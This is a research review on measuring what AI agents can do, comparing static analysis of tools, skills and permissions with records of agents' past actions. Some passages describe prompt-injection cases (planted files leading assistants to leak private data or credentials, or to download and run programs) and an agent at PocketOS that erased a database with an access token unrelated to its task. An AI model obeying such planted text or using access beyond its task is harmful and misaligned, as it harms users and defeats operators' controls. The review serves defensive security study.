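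The test runs offer some support for these results. Of the 91 skills that had declarations and used a comparable capability when run, 54 used one they had not declared. But most of the evidence comes from a model's reading of the code, and the researchers had to sort the model's 70 capability labels into groups afterwards.

Other researchers cannot easily check the labels because the scoring rules, prompts and full scan results are not public. Pandey and colleagues had not finished reviewing the flagged skills, so the study does not estimate how many flags were correct. Four of the five authors work for Metano Labs or another company, and Metano Labs built and operates the scanner. Metano Labs has an interest in showing that declarations and malware checks are not enough, although the study discloses this and describes many of its own weaknesses.

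### Control runs

The missing control runs are the easiest of these problems to fix. In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) first have a model read the skill, decide what its advertised job requires, and identify code that might do more. They then design a test for each suspicion. For example, if a document formatter might search for passwords, the test includes a fake password that the formatting task does not need.

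SkillSentry runs each task four times, with and without the skill and with and without the bait:

| | Ordinary environment | Environment with bait |
|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | What the agent does anyway | Whether the bait alone changes its behaviour |
| With the skill | What the skill adds | Whether the skill goes after the bait |

An action counts against the skill only if it was completed, did not occur in the matching run without the skill, can be traced to the skill's files and goes beyond the skill's advertised job. If the test never reaches the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry marks the result as unresolved instead of safe. This method could have shown which of the recorded shell commands and file writes Pandey and colleagues' skills had caused.

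On one benchmark, SkillSentry found 96% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4% of benign ones. A version of Cisco's scanner that uses a language model to read skills found 97% but wrongly flagged 54%. On another benchmark, the best scanner based on reading did slightly better overall than SkillSentry. These benchmarks measure how well SkillSentry detects unauthorised behaviour, so a skill that needs extensive access for its advertised job would pass even if it could do a lot of damage.

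### Servers, sandboxes and cloud accounts

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that searches an MCP server's code for risky patterns, then runs the server in a sandbox and sends it hostile inputs. Of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, static analysis detected two and test runs detected all nine.

This does not show that running the servers is the better method, because the static analyser could not read JavaScript, the language of the seven servers it missed. It detected both of the servers written in Python. The test also included no safe servers, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored nine out of nine. Five of the servers, with faults ranging from misleading names to outdated components, received the same risk score of 60.7 when run. That score may reflect what any JavaScript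 server does in the sandbox.

The two methods can also work together to restrict an agent. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from Brown University and gives the example of a tool that writes files but also sends usage data to an outside service, which its description omits. Static analysis of the tool's code finds both effects and summarises them for the application that runs the model. The application can then refuse to use the tool when the user is working on confidential code.

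Static analysis can show that a tool writes files, but usually not which ones, because the model supplies the file name when it calls the tool. An analyst relying on the code alone would have to reject the tool entirely to enforce a rule that the agent may write only in the project folder. In the Brown design, the tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that affects files or the network. The application sends the rules for each call, and the sandbox checks the actual file name against them. Static analysis then checks that the developer has sandboxed every such operation and that the tool cannot change the rules.

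Adam and colleagues compared four set-ups on three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one:

| Set-up | Acceptable versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers chose the scenarios to illustrate the problem, and the prototype was given a suitable policy for each one. A real system would have to work out from the user's request which files and websites the agent should be able to use. The prototype also handles only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make static analysis easier, and developers have to modify their tools to work with it. Static analysis cannot determine what shell commands will do, so the prototype runs them on a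 temporary copy of the files and checks the changes before keeping them.

For a simpler comparison, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends that companies running agents in its cloud regularly check each agent's permissions against its CloudTrail activity and remove access it does not use. Software can do this daily for every agent, building on the unused-access findings that Access Analyzer already produces. People should also review the results, more often for agents that can change important data than for those that only provide information.

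Human review is necessary because an unused permission may still be needed for upcoming work, such as closing the company's books in January. Reviewers can also judge whether an agent's access still suits its role. AWS advises companies to set up immediate alerts for permission changes, since an agent could gain dangerous access the day after a review.

This comparison finds permissions that an agent has but does not use. It cannot find permissions that the agent uses without needing them. If the office assistant reads every private message in the mailbox each week, that permission will always appear to be in use, even if its work doesn't require it. SkillScope tests for unnecessary use by removing an action and repeating the task.

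## Does static analysis find every action an agent can take?

Comparing an agent's permissions with its activity reveals all its excess access only if the list of permissions is complete. A static analysis report must also be complete to set an upper limit on the agent's exposure and let an analyst safely ignore any action that is not in it. If the report has gaps, the agent may still be able to take an action that is missing from it, just as it may be able to take one that is missing from a runtime trace.

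### Code that runs but is missing from the analysis

The best measurement of such gaps comes from phone apps. Samhi and colleagues ran 13 static analysers on 1,000 Android apps from 2023 and extracted the call graph each one built. They then inserted a logging statement into every method and operated each app for five minutes with a program that generates random input. Any method that ran must be reachable, so its absence from a call graph is an error by the analyser. On average, the analysers missed 61% of the methods that ran.

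The main cause is code that Android calls on the app's behalf. In the study's example, an app defines a task with a method named `doInBackground` and starts the task by calling `execute`. The `execute` method is part of Android, which then runs `doInBackground`. Analysers often leave out Android's own code because there is so much of it, so they find no call to `doInBackground` and treat it as code that never runs. They also miss any code reachable only through `doInBackground`. About 20% of the missed methods were like `doInBackground`, with no call to them in the app, and the other 80% were reached through such methods.

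More precise settings removed more real calls, although in theory a more precise analysis removes only calls that cannot happen. FlowDroid, an analyser that looks for data leaks, missed an average of 1,294 methods per app at its least precise setting and 1,965 at its most precise.

The true share of missed code could be higher than 61%. The test runs reached only 8% of the methods in an average app, and the comparison uses only the 126 apps that every analyser could process, which are probably among the simplest. But missing a method doesn't always mean missing an action. Many of the missed methods may do nothing sensitive, and an analyser that misses one upload may find another and correctly report that the app uses the network. The figure also applies only to analysers that discard code they consider unreachable. Stowaway avoided this error by counting sensitive calls anywhere in an app,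 but it also counted some calls that never happen.

Later work found similar gaps in Python, a common language for MCP servers. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) checked results from Joern, a code analyser, against runs of two command-line programs. Joern's call graph had no path to 123 of the 134 functions in asciinema, which records terminal sessions, but 113 of the 123 ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

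A few gaps caused much of the error. For example, asciinema stores the code for the user's chosen command as a value and calls it later, and Joern did not identify that code. Adding four missing links of this kind made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The analysis had also marked five security warnings as unreachable, but all five were in functions that ran.

The two researchers chose programs for which Joern disagreed with a hand-made call graph, so their error rates are not typical. They also cite earlier results for larger samples of Java and Python programs. The table expresses all these results as the share of what ran that the static analysis had found:

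| Software | Unit compared | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 31 Java programs | Call graph (median) | 88% |
| Sublist3r (Python) | Functions | 73% |
| 39 Python projects | Calls | 49% |
| 126 Android apps | Methods (average of 13 analysers) | 39% |
| asciinema (Python) | Functions | 9% |

Most of the misses in the 39 Python projects came from calls on Python's built-in types, which probably matter little for exposure.

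Different analysers can also give opposite results for the same code. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that wraps a call in a lambda, a small function that the program can pass around as a value. With default settings, the analyser WALA finds the call and Soot does not, so a Soot user would get no warning about a flaw in the code that the lambda calls.

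Attempts to find the calls that static analysis misses have had mixed results. Samhi and colleagues examined a published list of 19,510 methods that Android might call. It contained only 379 of the 1.08 million methods they had recorded, though each of the 379 could lead an analyser to many more. *A Hybrid Information Flow Analysis Framework for Android Hybrid Apps* (2026) describes a more cautious approach for apps that also run JavaScript. If the analysis cannot tell which script an app will run, it assumes that the script could make every call available to it. The result includes all the real calls and many that may never happen.

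### General-purpose tools

General-purpose tools are one further difficulty with agents, because a single entry in the tool list stands for an open-ended set of actions. One coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a shell as its only tool for reading, searching and editing code. The shell tool does not track which files a command touches.

Stein found that general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, although only about 21% of published servers offer them. Of these downloads, 94% were of servers that let an agent change things as well as read them.

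Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, listed one coding agent's tools and sorted what they could do into ten kinds of effect. The agent could still produce five of the ten through its shell after every tool dedicated to them was removed. Only 30% of the tools were visible at the start of a session, because the agent loaded the rest later, but that 30% included the shell and was enough to produce all ten effects.

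A report that lists the shell as "runs commands" is accurate but easy to misread, because a reader who counts entries will treat the shell like any other tool. A cautious analyst would list it as "anything the user's account can do", which makes the report complete but much less informative.

### Tools that analysts cannot read or that change

The office assistant might get a calendar tool from a server run by another company. The tool's description mentions only looking up appointments, but the server could also keep a copy of every request. An analyst without the server's code can't discover this through static analysis.

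*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered a remote connection but no public code. Code that is supposed to be public may also be unavailable. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) tried to collect the code of all 21,643 servers in a later snapshot of the registry and succeeded for 14,353 (66%). More than 2,500 of the others pointed to code repositories that no longer existed. For a remote server, the analyst also needs proof that the server runs the published code. Adam and colleagues would get this proof from special hardware that can certify which program a machine is running.

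A tool's description can reveal some risks without the code. For example, a tool that fetches web pages has to bring outside text to the model, however its developer wrote it. Using only descriptions and argument lists, Zhang and colleagues' program identified 94 of 95 tools that could pass an attacker's instructions to the model. But they assume the descriptions are truthful, so their method cannot uncover a function the developer has hidden. Developers of skills also often declare less than the skill can do. *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore treats developers' declarations as untrusted and adds evidence from test runs and, where available, source code.

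Tools can also change after an analyst has checked them. The calendar tool might start sending invitations, or its address might start leading to another company's machine. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or connection address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers moved their remote connection to another host. Some of these changes may be harmless, since the 40.6% includes servers whose developers only reworded a description. The registry does not record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure changes to the tools themselves.

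*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. An old report on a server may therefore have been correct when the analyst wrote it but be outdated now. Users who install software on their own machines can keep the checked version and repeat the analysis before updating, but the operator of a remote server can change it at any time.

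### Instructions in plain language

An agent's behaviour also depends on text that ordinary code analysers cannot interpret. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that anyone who controls text the model reads, such as a tool description or a document, can influence the agent without changing any code. In early 2025, attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, the text led it to send out data from private repositories through a second tool.

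A scanner that reads only a skill's scripts would have missed most of the over-privileged skills in the SkillScope survey. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes extending static analysis to prompts, tool definitions and policies. For example, a check could find that a company requires the user's confirmation before an irreversible action but the prompt has no instruction about when to ask for it. Adding the instruction would not guarantee that the model follows it.

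Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clawed and Dangerous* that no static analysis or limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of what an agent will do, but a weaker objection to an upper limit on what it can do. An analyst who assumes that the model could call any tool in any order has already allowed for whatever new inputs might lead it to do. The limit becomes unreliable if the analyst narrows it by trusting the instructions, for instance by excluding deletion because the prompt forbids it.

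### Credentials within reach

At PocketOS, the agent that erased the database used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Chen and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case. A developer asks an agent to summarise problem reports on GitHub, and one report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's Amazon cloud credentials, send them to an outside server and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own access to files, commands and the network, so each step looks like an ordinary local action.

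An analyst could search the machine for credentials and look up the rights attached to each one. The results would go out of date whenever someone saved a new key, and the lookup would have to cover every service that issues keys. None of these studies measures how many usable credentials a typical agent can reach, but there is some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that 1,210 servers in the registry (6.4%) require users to supply a secret, such as an access key, before connecting. Kraishan also found a few keys in the servers' public code that appeared to be live.

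### Harmless tools that become harmful together

In one example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to copy a settings file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The settings file contains a private key, so publishing the project exposes it. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Copying files and publishing code are both normal functions, and a reviewer who checked each tool separately would find nothing wrong.

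*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) shows how much a review of individual servers can miss. Of 1,360 MCP servers, 121 had a tool that brings in outside content, 149 had one that reads private data, and 89 had one that sends data out. Only two servers had all three kinds of tool and could support a complete data theft on their own. But choosing one server from each group gives about 1.6 million combinations, nearly all of which use more than one server.

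Static analysis can find harmful combinations of tools if it covers all of an agent's tools at once. The analyst needs to know which tools the user has installed together, and a marketplace that reviews one server at a time does not have that information. Such an analysis would also flag many agents that never combine the tools harmfully.

### When the limit includes almost everything

An analyst can respond to all these gaps by treating anything unknown as possible. Suppose that U is everything a user's account can do on a laptop, including with any credentials stored there. For an agent with an unrestricted command line, a complete report has to include all of U. If two agents run under the same account with unrestricted command lines, and neither has access from elsewhere, their reports are identical:

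S₁ = S₂ = U.

One agent might only format documents while another installs software all day, and comparing their static analysis reports would not show this difference. Similarly, Cihon and colleagues' action score put eight of ten AutoGen applications at the same level.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran into a similar problem when they tried to correct Joern's errors. They wrote a rule that changes a function's result from "unreachable" to "unknown" if there are signs that the call graph is incomplete near it. In asciinema, the rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong results but none of the five wrongly dismissed security warnings. On a set of code libraries, with every public function and the constructors of public classes treated as possible starting points, it changed all 5,322 "unreachable" results to "unknown". This left no functions falsely labeled as safe, but the results could not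 help in deciding which functions to check.

### Limits set by a sandbox or access policy

An analyst can get a narrower limit by examining the barriers around the agent instead of its code. Suppose the office assistant's commands run in a sandbox that contains only the notes folder and can connect only to the mail service. The packing script cannot read the salary file or contact the stranger's server, whatever the script contains and whatever the model decides. An access policy can also limit the agent, and a solver such as Zelkova can prove which requests the policy allows. The analyst then has to understand a fairly short list of rules instead of every tool, skill and possible instruction.

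This limit also allows fairer comparisons. An agent whose shell can open only one folder gets a lower rating than one whose shell can open the whole laptop, which reflects a real difference between them even if their tool lists are identical.

The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail for the office assistant:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Every route to an action passes through the barrier | The mail server runs outside the sandbox and can read the whole laptop |
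| The barrier works as designed | A flaw in the sandbox software lets a command escape |
| The rules match what the user intends | An approved website also accepts uploads |
| The rules stay the same, or the analyst checks each change | The agent can edit the sandbox's settings |
| No outside program does more for the agent than the rules suggest | The payroll mailbox replies with a payslip |

Adam and colleagues state some of these assumptions. They assume the policy is correct and do not protect against tampering with the server's machine or operating system. Their prototype controls web access by domain, so it cannot let an agent read posts on a social media site but stop it from publishing one. Their static check for missing sandboxes supports the first assumption, but only for the tool's own code.

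The sandbox itself also needs testing, since agents have got past restrictions that their operators expected to hold.

### Comparing reports with later actions

The most direct test of a static report is to find out how many of an agent's later actions it had listed. An analyst would write the report, leave it unchanged, and record the agent's work for some time afterwards. If S is the set of actions in the report and O is the set observed later, the share found is

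|S ∩ O| / |O|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of actions in a set and S ∩ O contains the actions in both. If the office assistant performs ten kinds of action in a month and the report had listed nine, the share is 90%. A single omission disproves the claim of a complete limit, and its importance depends on whether the missing action was checking the time or uploading the salary file.

A report that lists every possible action would have a share found of 100%, so the test also needs to measure width. If V is a fixed vocabulary of possible actions and S is the set of actions the report lists, width could be |S| / |V|. A useful report would have a high share found and a low width.

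Existing studies of agents only partly substitute for this test. In Pandey and colleagues' survey, code reading flagged 58% of the skills that test runs flagged for risk, but both methods could flag a skill for unrelated reasons. Takashita planted eight security holes in a trading program. A static check caught all eight, while a search for forbidden text caught two. This is encouraging, but someone who plants the holes may choose kinds that the check was built to find.

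A fair test of static analysis would use agents in ordinary work and record operating system events as well as tool calls, because a file upload may appear only in the system events. It should also identify why the analysis missed each action, since the remedies differ. If most of the missed actions came from updated tools, analysts could repeat the analysis after each update. If they came from stored credentials, analysts would need to search the agent's environment for them. An action missing from a report based on a sandbox's rules would be more urgent, because it would mean the agent had found a way around the sandbox or the analyst had misunderstood the rules.

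## How much does a record of past actions leave out?

An analyst can test a record of past actions the same way as a static report, by checking how many of the agent's later actions already appear in it. Short test runs can leave out a lot. Samhi and colleagues' runs reached only 8% of the methods in an average app, and Pandey and colleagues' runs used a shell for about one skill in twelve, although half the skills could run shell commands. Such runs do not justify the confidence of people who measure exposure from behaviour, who presume that an action absent from thousands of calls is too rare to matter much. Records of real use are much longer, and statistical methods can give a rough idea of what they leave out.

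### How rare is an action that has never occurred?

Suppose the office assistant has made 10,000 tool calls and never deleted a message. If each call has the same chance p of being a deletion, whatever the other calls were, then the chance of seeing no deletions in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 calls without a deletion, the limit is 3 in 10,000. An assistant with that rate would delete about three messages in its next 10,000 calls, so even this record cannot rule out regular deletions. After forty weekly summaries without a deletion, the assistant might still delete something in up to 7% of future summaries. A limit of one in a million would require three million calls without a deletion.

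The true rate may be far below the limit, and it is zero if the assistant has no means of deleting mail.

### The chance of something new

The 3/n rule covers one action that the analyst has already thought of. The Good–Turing estimate covers every kind of action missing from the record, including those nobody has thought of. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n calls, then

chance that the next call is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁/n.

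If 12 kinds of call appear exactly once in a record of 10,000 calls, an estimated 0.12% of future calls, or about 12 of the next 10,000, will be of kinds that the record does not contain.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why kinds seen only once are informative. If a call is the only one of its kind in the record, it would have surprised someone who had seen only the other calls. Leaving out each of the n calls in turn therefore gives f₁ surprises, one for each kind seen only once.

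Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied such estimates to software testing by treating it like a survey of wildlife. Each test input is an animal, and each path through the program is a species. In one example, a testing tool called AFL fed altered image files to libjpeg-turbo, a program library that reads images:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance of a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
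| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

None of the inputs crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, the estimate is also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme stresses that the estimate applies only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. Similarly, an estimate from the office assistant's weekly summaries applies only to more weekly summaries.

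For an agent, the estimate also depends on how the analyst defines a kind of action. If every shell command counts as "runs a command", the record may contain no kind that appears only once, which would make the estimate zero. If commands count as different whenever their text differs, most may appear only once, and the estimate could exceed 50%. A definition suited to measuring exposure would distinguish actions by what they do, what data they use and where they send it. Even then, the estimate gives only the chance of a new kind of action, which could be as harmless as checking the time or as harmful as sending out the salary file.

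The estimate is fragile in small samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers fall into six groups, three of which contain a single answer, so the estimated chance of a new kind of answer is 3/15, or 20%. The estimate would rise to 27% with one more single-answer group and fall to 13% with one fewer. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when the sample contains many kinds seen only once.

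### Calls that are not independent

Both calculations assume that the calls are independent draws from the same distribution, but each of an agent's calls depends on the task and on the results of earlier calls. Suppose the 10,000 calls come from 200 tasks, and the task determines whether the agent deletes anything. The record then contains only 200 independent observations, and the 3/n limit is 1.5% of tasks. If all 200 tasks came from a few users with similar habits, the record is even weaker evidence.

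The Good–Turing estimate can be too low when calls depend on earlier ones. Pananjady and colleagues describe a sequence that usually repeats its last item and, at most a quarter of the time, draws a new one from a very large set. Unseen items can account for at least three quarters of the probability, while the Good–Turing estimate averages at most one quarter. Similarly, an agent that starts an unfamiliar job may make five calls of the same new kind in a row. The estimate is based on kinds seen exactly once, so it doesn't count that kind. Pananjady and colleagues address this by ignoring the neighbouring calls when checking whether a kind appears elsewhere in the record.

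The estimate can also be too high if several new kinds appear together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose hundredth test run enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of program parts seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such part, which gives three runs and an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. The equivalent for an agent is to count the tasks that include an action seen only once, instead of counting the actions.

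Neither correction is enough when the tests adapt to earlier results. Some testing tools build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of finding a given error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. An attacker who revises a malicious email after each failure creates the same problem for anyone estimating risk from an agent's past record.

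### How much agents vary from run to run

The best measurements of variation in tool choice come from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, which ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models. Each task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences, depending on the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. For deliberately vague requests, such as preparing for tomorrow's meetings, argument similarity fell to 0.52.

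The study calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. That is less reassuring about exposure, since the argument that varies may be an email's recipient. The study's scoring checks that the agent called the required tools, used suitable values for key arguments and answered the request. It does not check for unnecessary calls, so an agent that completed the task and also emailed a stranger could receive full marks.

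The six models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, with five runs per task. The agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Upgrading an agent's model might therefore make the agent's behaviour more varied.

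*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures results more than actions, but it shows how little one run reveals. The study collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. One agent solved 53% of problems at least once in five attempts but only 16% in all five. Results still varied when the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, was set to zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

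*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) ran each of 739 questions ten times through a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. The agent found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%. Among pairs of runs with different answers, 5.9% first diverged in the choice of tools or document collections, and 43.9% in how the agent searched. The last two figures leave out pairs that reached the same answer by different routes, which would also matter when measuring exposure.

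### Changed conditions

A long record of an agent's actions under one set of conditions may not predict what it does under another. An agent may choose different tools for the same request if its model or prompt changes. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected some models' success much more than others'. New tools also add actions that the old record could not have contained. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, so a record of simple tasks may make an agent look more predictable than it is.

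Some agents also change as they work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests whether using information from earlier runs to guide later ones reduces inconsistent planning. This may make the agent more consistent, but the runs are then no longer independent, and the earliest ones come from an agent with less guidance.

Attackers can cause the largest departures from an agent's recorded behavior. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a coding assistant that sets up a Python project whose introductory file contains a planted instruction to download and run a program. A record of the assistant's work on a thousand honest projects would contain no such download.

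The studies of repeated runs do not measure how much attacks change an agent's overall choice of tools, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks. Tests with planted instructions give some idea of the size of the effect. In the SkillGuard study, attacks succeeded more than a third of the time when nothing blocked them. If the harmful action had never occurred in 10,000 ordinary runs, the 3/n limit on its rate would be 0.03%, less than a thousandth of the rate under attack.

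An agent that is easily misled can also have a clean record in real use. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack, and a third of attacks succeed. A record of 10,000 runs would then have about a 70% chance of containing no successful attack. The record only puts an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks across all runs, which depends on how many attackers have tried as well as on how easily the agent is misled. If more attackers targeted the agent, successful attacks could become common without any change in the agent.

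Test environments also lack some details of real use. A test mailbox may contain no private messages, and its payroll address may not reply with a payslip. Actions that depend on those details cannot appear in the trace, however many times the test runs.

### Gaps in the record itself

The 3/n rule also assumes that the record would contain the action if it had occurred. If the log captures only a share s of occurrences, chosen at random, the limit rises to

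p ≈ 3/(s × n).

A log that keeps a tenth of 10,000 calls therefore gives a limit of 3 in 1,000. If the log never captures the action, no number of calls gives a limit. For example, a log that contains only tool calls doesn't capture an upload inside a script, and a log that covers only management actions doesn't capture the reading of a customer file.

Gaps that affect rare actions especially distort the Good–Turing estimate, because it depends on the kinds of action seen only once. Anthropic's study of a million tool calls left out groups of actions that too few customers performed. This protects privacy, but it may also remove many of the kinds seen only once. An analyst who applied the formula to the published groups would estimate that almost nothing was missing.

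Cloud reports on unused access have narrower gaps. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the service reports unused permissions for roles, but only unused passwords and access keys for individual users. An agent that runs as a user with an active key could therefore hold many unused permissions that never appear in the report.

### The job that runs every January

If an agent closes a company's accounts each January and finishes on the 10th, a review of the past 90 days will list its permission to do so as unused from mid-April until the next January. A review on a random day would make this mistake about three quarters of the time.

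The agent might make 10,000 calls between April and June without closing any accounts. The 3/n limit of 0.03% would be correct for similar calls in those months but would not apply to January, because spring calls are not a random sample of the year's work. If the reviewer removed the permission to close accounts, the job would fail, but if the reviewer kept it, an attacker could use it all year.

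A 400-day window would catch the job, but it would also include more outdated evidence. If the company replaced the agent's model in March, a review in June would rely mostly on the old model's behaviour. A newly installed agent has no such history. Longer windows are useful for finding regular but infrequent jobs, as long as the analyst separates the periods before and after major changes. For planned work, asking the agent's owner for a calendar is simpler.

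### Testing what the record lacks

An analyst can write tests for actions that static analysis found but the record lacks, much as SkillScope did for suspect actions, instead of waiting for rare actions to occur. Such tests can prove that an action is possible, but they cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the analyst chose the tasks to trigger it. They also cannot target actions that the static analysis missed.

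Tests can cover unusual conditions by introducing faults deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues made tools, logins and connections fail with a probability of 20% and found that most models still completed nearly as many tasks as before. Their robustness score compares only the number of tasks completed with and without the faults, so an agent that responded to a failed login by searching for another access token, as the one at PocketOS did, could score as robust. A test of exposure would need to record what the agent did to recover.

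Repeating each task also helps, but rare actions require many runs. The table gives the chance of missing an action entirely if runs are independent:

| Share of runs in which the action occurs | Missed in 1 run | Missed in 10 runs | Missed in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Several of these studies run each task ten times, which is enough to reveal common alternatives but would probably miss an action that occurs once in a hundred runs. Running many different tasks may reveal more actions than repeating a few, if the agent's actions depend mainly on the task.

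Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a limited test. They estimate the probability p, however small, that each request produces a given unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the worst request in a much larger set.

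When 900 requests were used to predict the results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, the forecasting method underestimated the worst request's risk about a third of the time. Most of the experiments tested text from older Claude models, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, so accuracy could differ for tool calls. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, so an analyst testing an agent would have to include hostile inputs in the sample and repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or tools changed.

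## Which measure better predicts harm?

Predicting an agent's actions is only part of predicting harm, because most actions do no damage, including most that an analyst has never seen before. Harm can also start in three ways. A component may be malicious, like the packing script that uploads the office assistant's salary file. An attacker may turn an honest agent against its user, for example by planting instructions in an email. Or the agent may make a mistake, as the one at PocketOS did. Evidence that predicts one of these may not help much in predicting the others. In Pandey and colleagues' survey of skills, four fifths of the most exposed skills were judged benign, so even a perfect test for malice would leave most of the exposure in place.

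### Probability times severity

An agent's expected harm over a year is

H = Σ p(a) × s(a),

where the sum covers every reachable action a, p(a) is the chance that the agent takes the action during the year, and s(a) is the loss if it does. A chain, such as reading a file and then mailing it, counts as one action. The table uses invented figures for the office assistant:

| Action | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss |
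|---|---|---|---|
| Mail a summary to the wrong team | 20% | $500 | $100 |
| Permanently delete the mailbox | 0.1% | $200,000 | $200 |
| Send the salary file to a stranger | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

Two actions that a year's record would almost certainly not contain account for $700 of the $800 total. If the true chance of deletion were 1%, the total would more than triple, and a year without a deletion would barely help to show whether the chance was 1% or the lower figure used here.

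Static analysis determines which rows belong in the table. It can remove a row, for instance by confirming that a sandbox keeps the salary file out of the assistant's reach, but it gives no probability for the rows that remain. Runtime observation gives good probability estimates for common actions, such as the misdirected summary, but only weak upper limits for rare ones.

An analyst cannot tell from either method how severe an action would be. The code may show that an agent can delete a database, and a trace may show which one it deleted, but the loss depends on who relies on the data and whether a backup exists. The analyst has to learn this from the systems around the agent.

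The probability has a part for each way that harm can begin. As long as the chances are small,

p(a) ≈ p_component(a) + p_attack(a) + p_mistake(a).

The two methods contribute different things to each part:

| Origin of the harm | From permissions and code | From records of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious component | Hidden actions, if the analyst can read the files | Whether the action occurs, if a test triggers it |
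| Attack on the agent | The actions an attacker could choose from | How often planted instructions succeed in tests, but not how often attackers will try |
| The agent's own mistake | Which mistakes its access would let it make | How often it makes them, or nearly makes them, in similar work |

An attacker can look for the most damaging action the agent's permissions allow, even if the agent has never taken it, so permissions should predict the damage from attacks better than observed behaviour does. Mistakes usually arise from the work the agent is doing, so a record of similar work should be the better predictor of how often they happen. These expectations need testing.

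### One malware classifier, two kinds of evidence

The closest controlled comparison concerns malicious components. In *A Family of Droids*, Onwuzurike, Almeida and colleagues (2018) trained the same kind of malware classifier on Android apps' code, on records of the apps running, and on both together.

The classifier uses the order in which an app calls Android's functions. An honest messaging app might receive a text message, read it and display it, while a malicious one forwards every message before displaying it. To keep the number of patterns manageable, the researchers replaced each call with its broad family, such as `android` or `java`, or with one of about 338 narrower packages. They then calculated how often a call from one group followed a call from another. If n(i, j) is the number of times that group j follows group i, the feature is

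P(j | i) = n(i, j) / Σₖ n(i, k).

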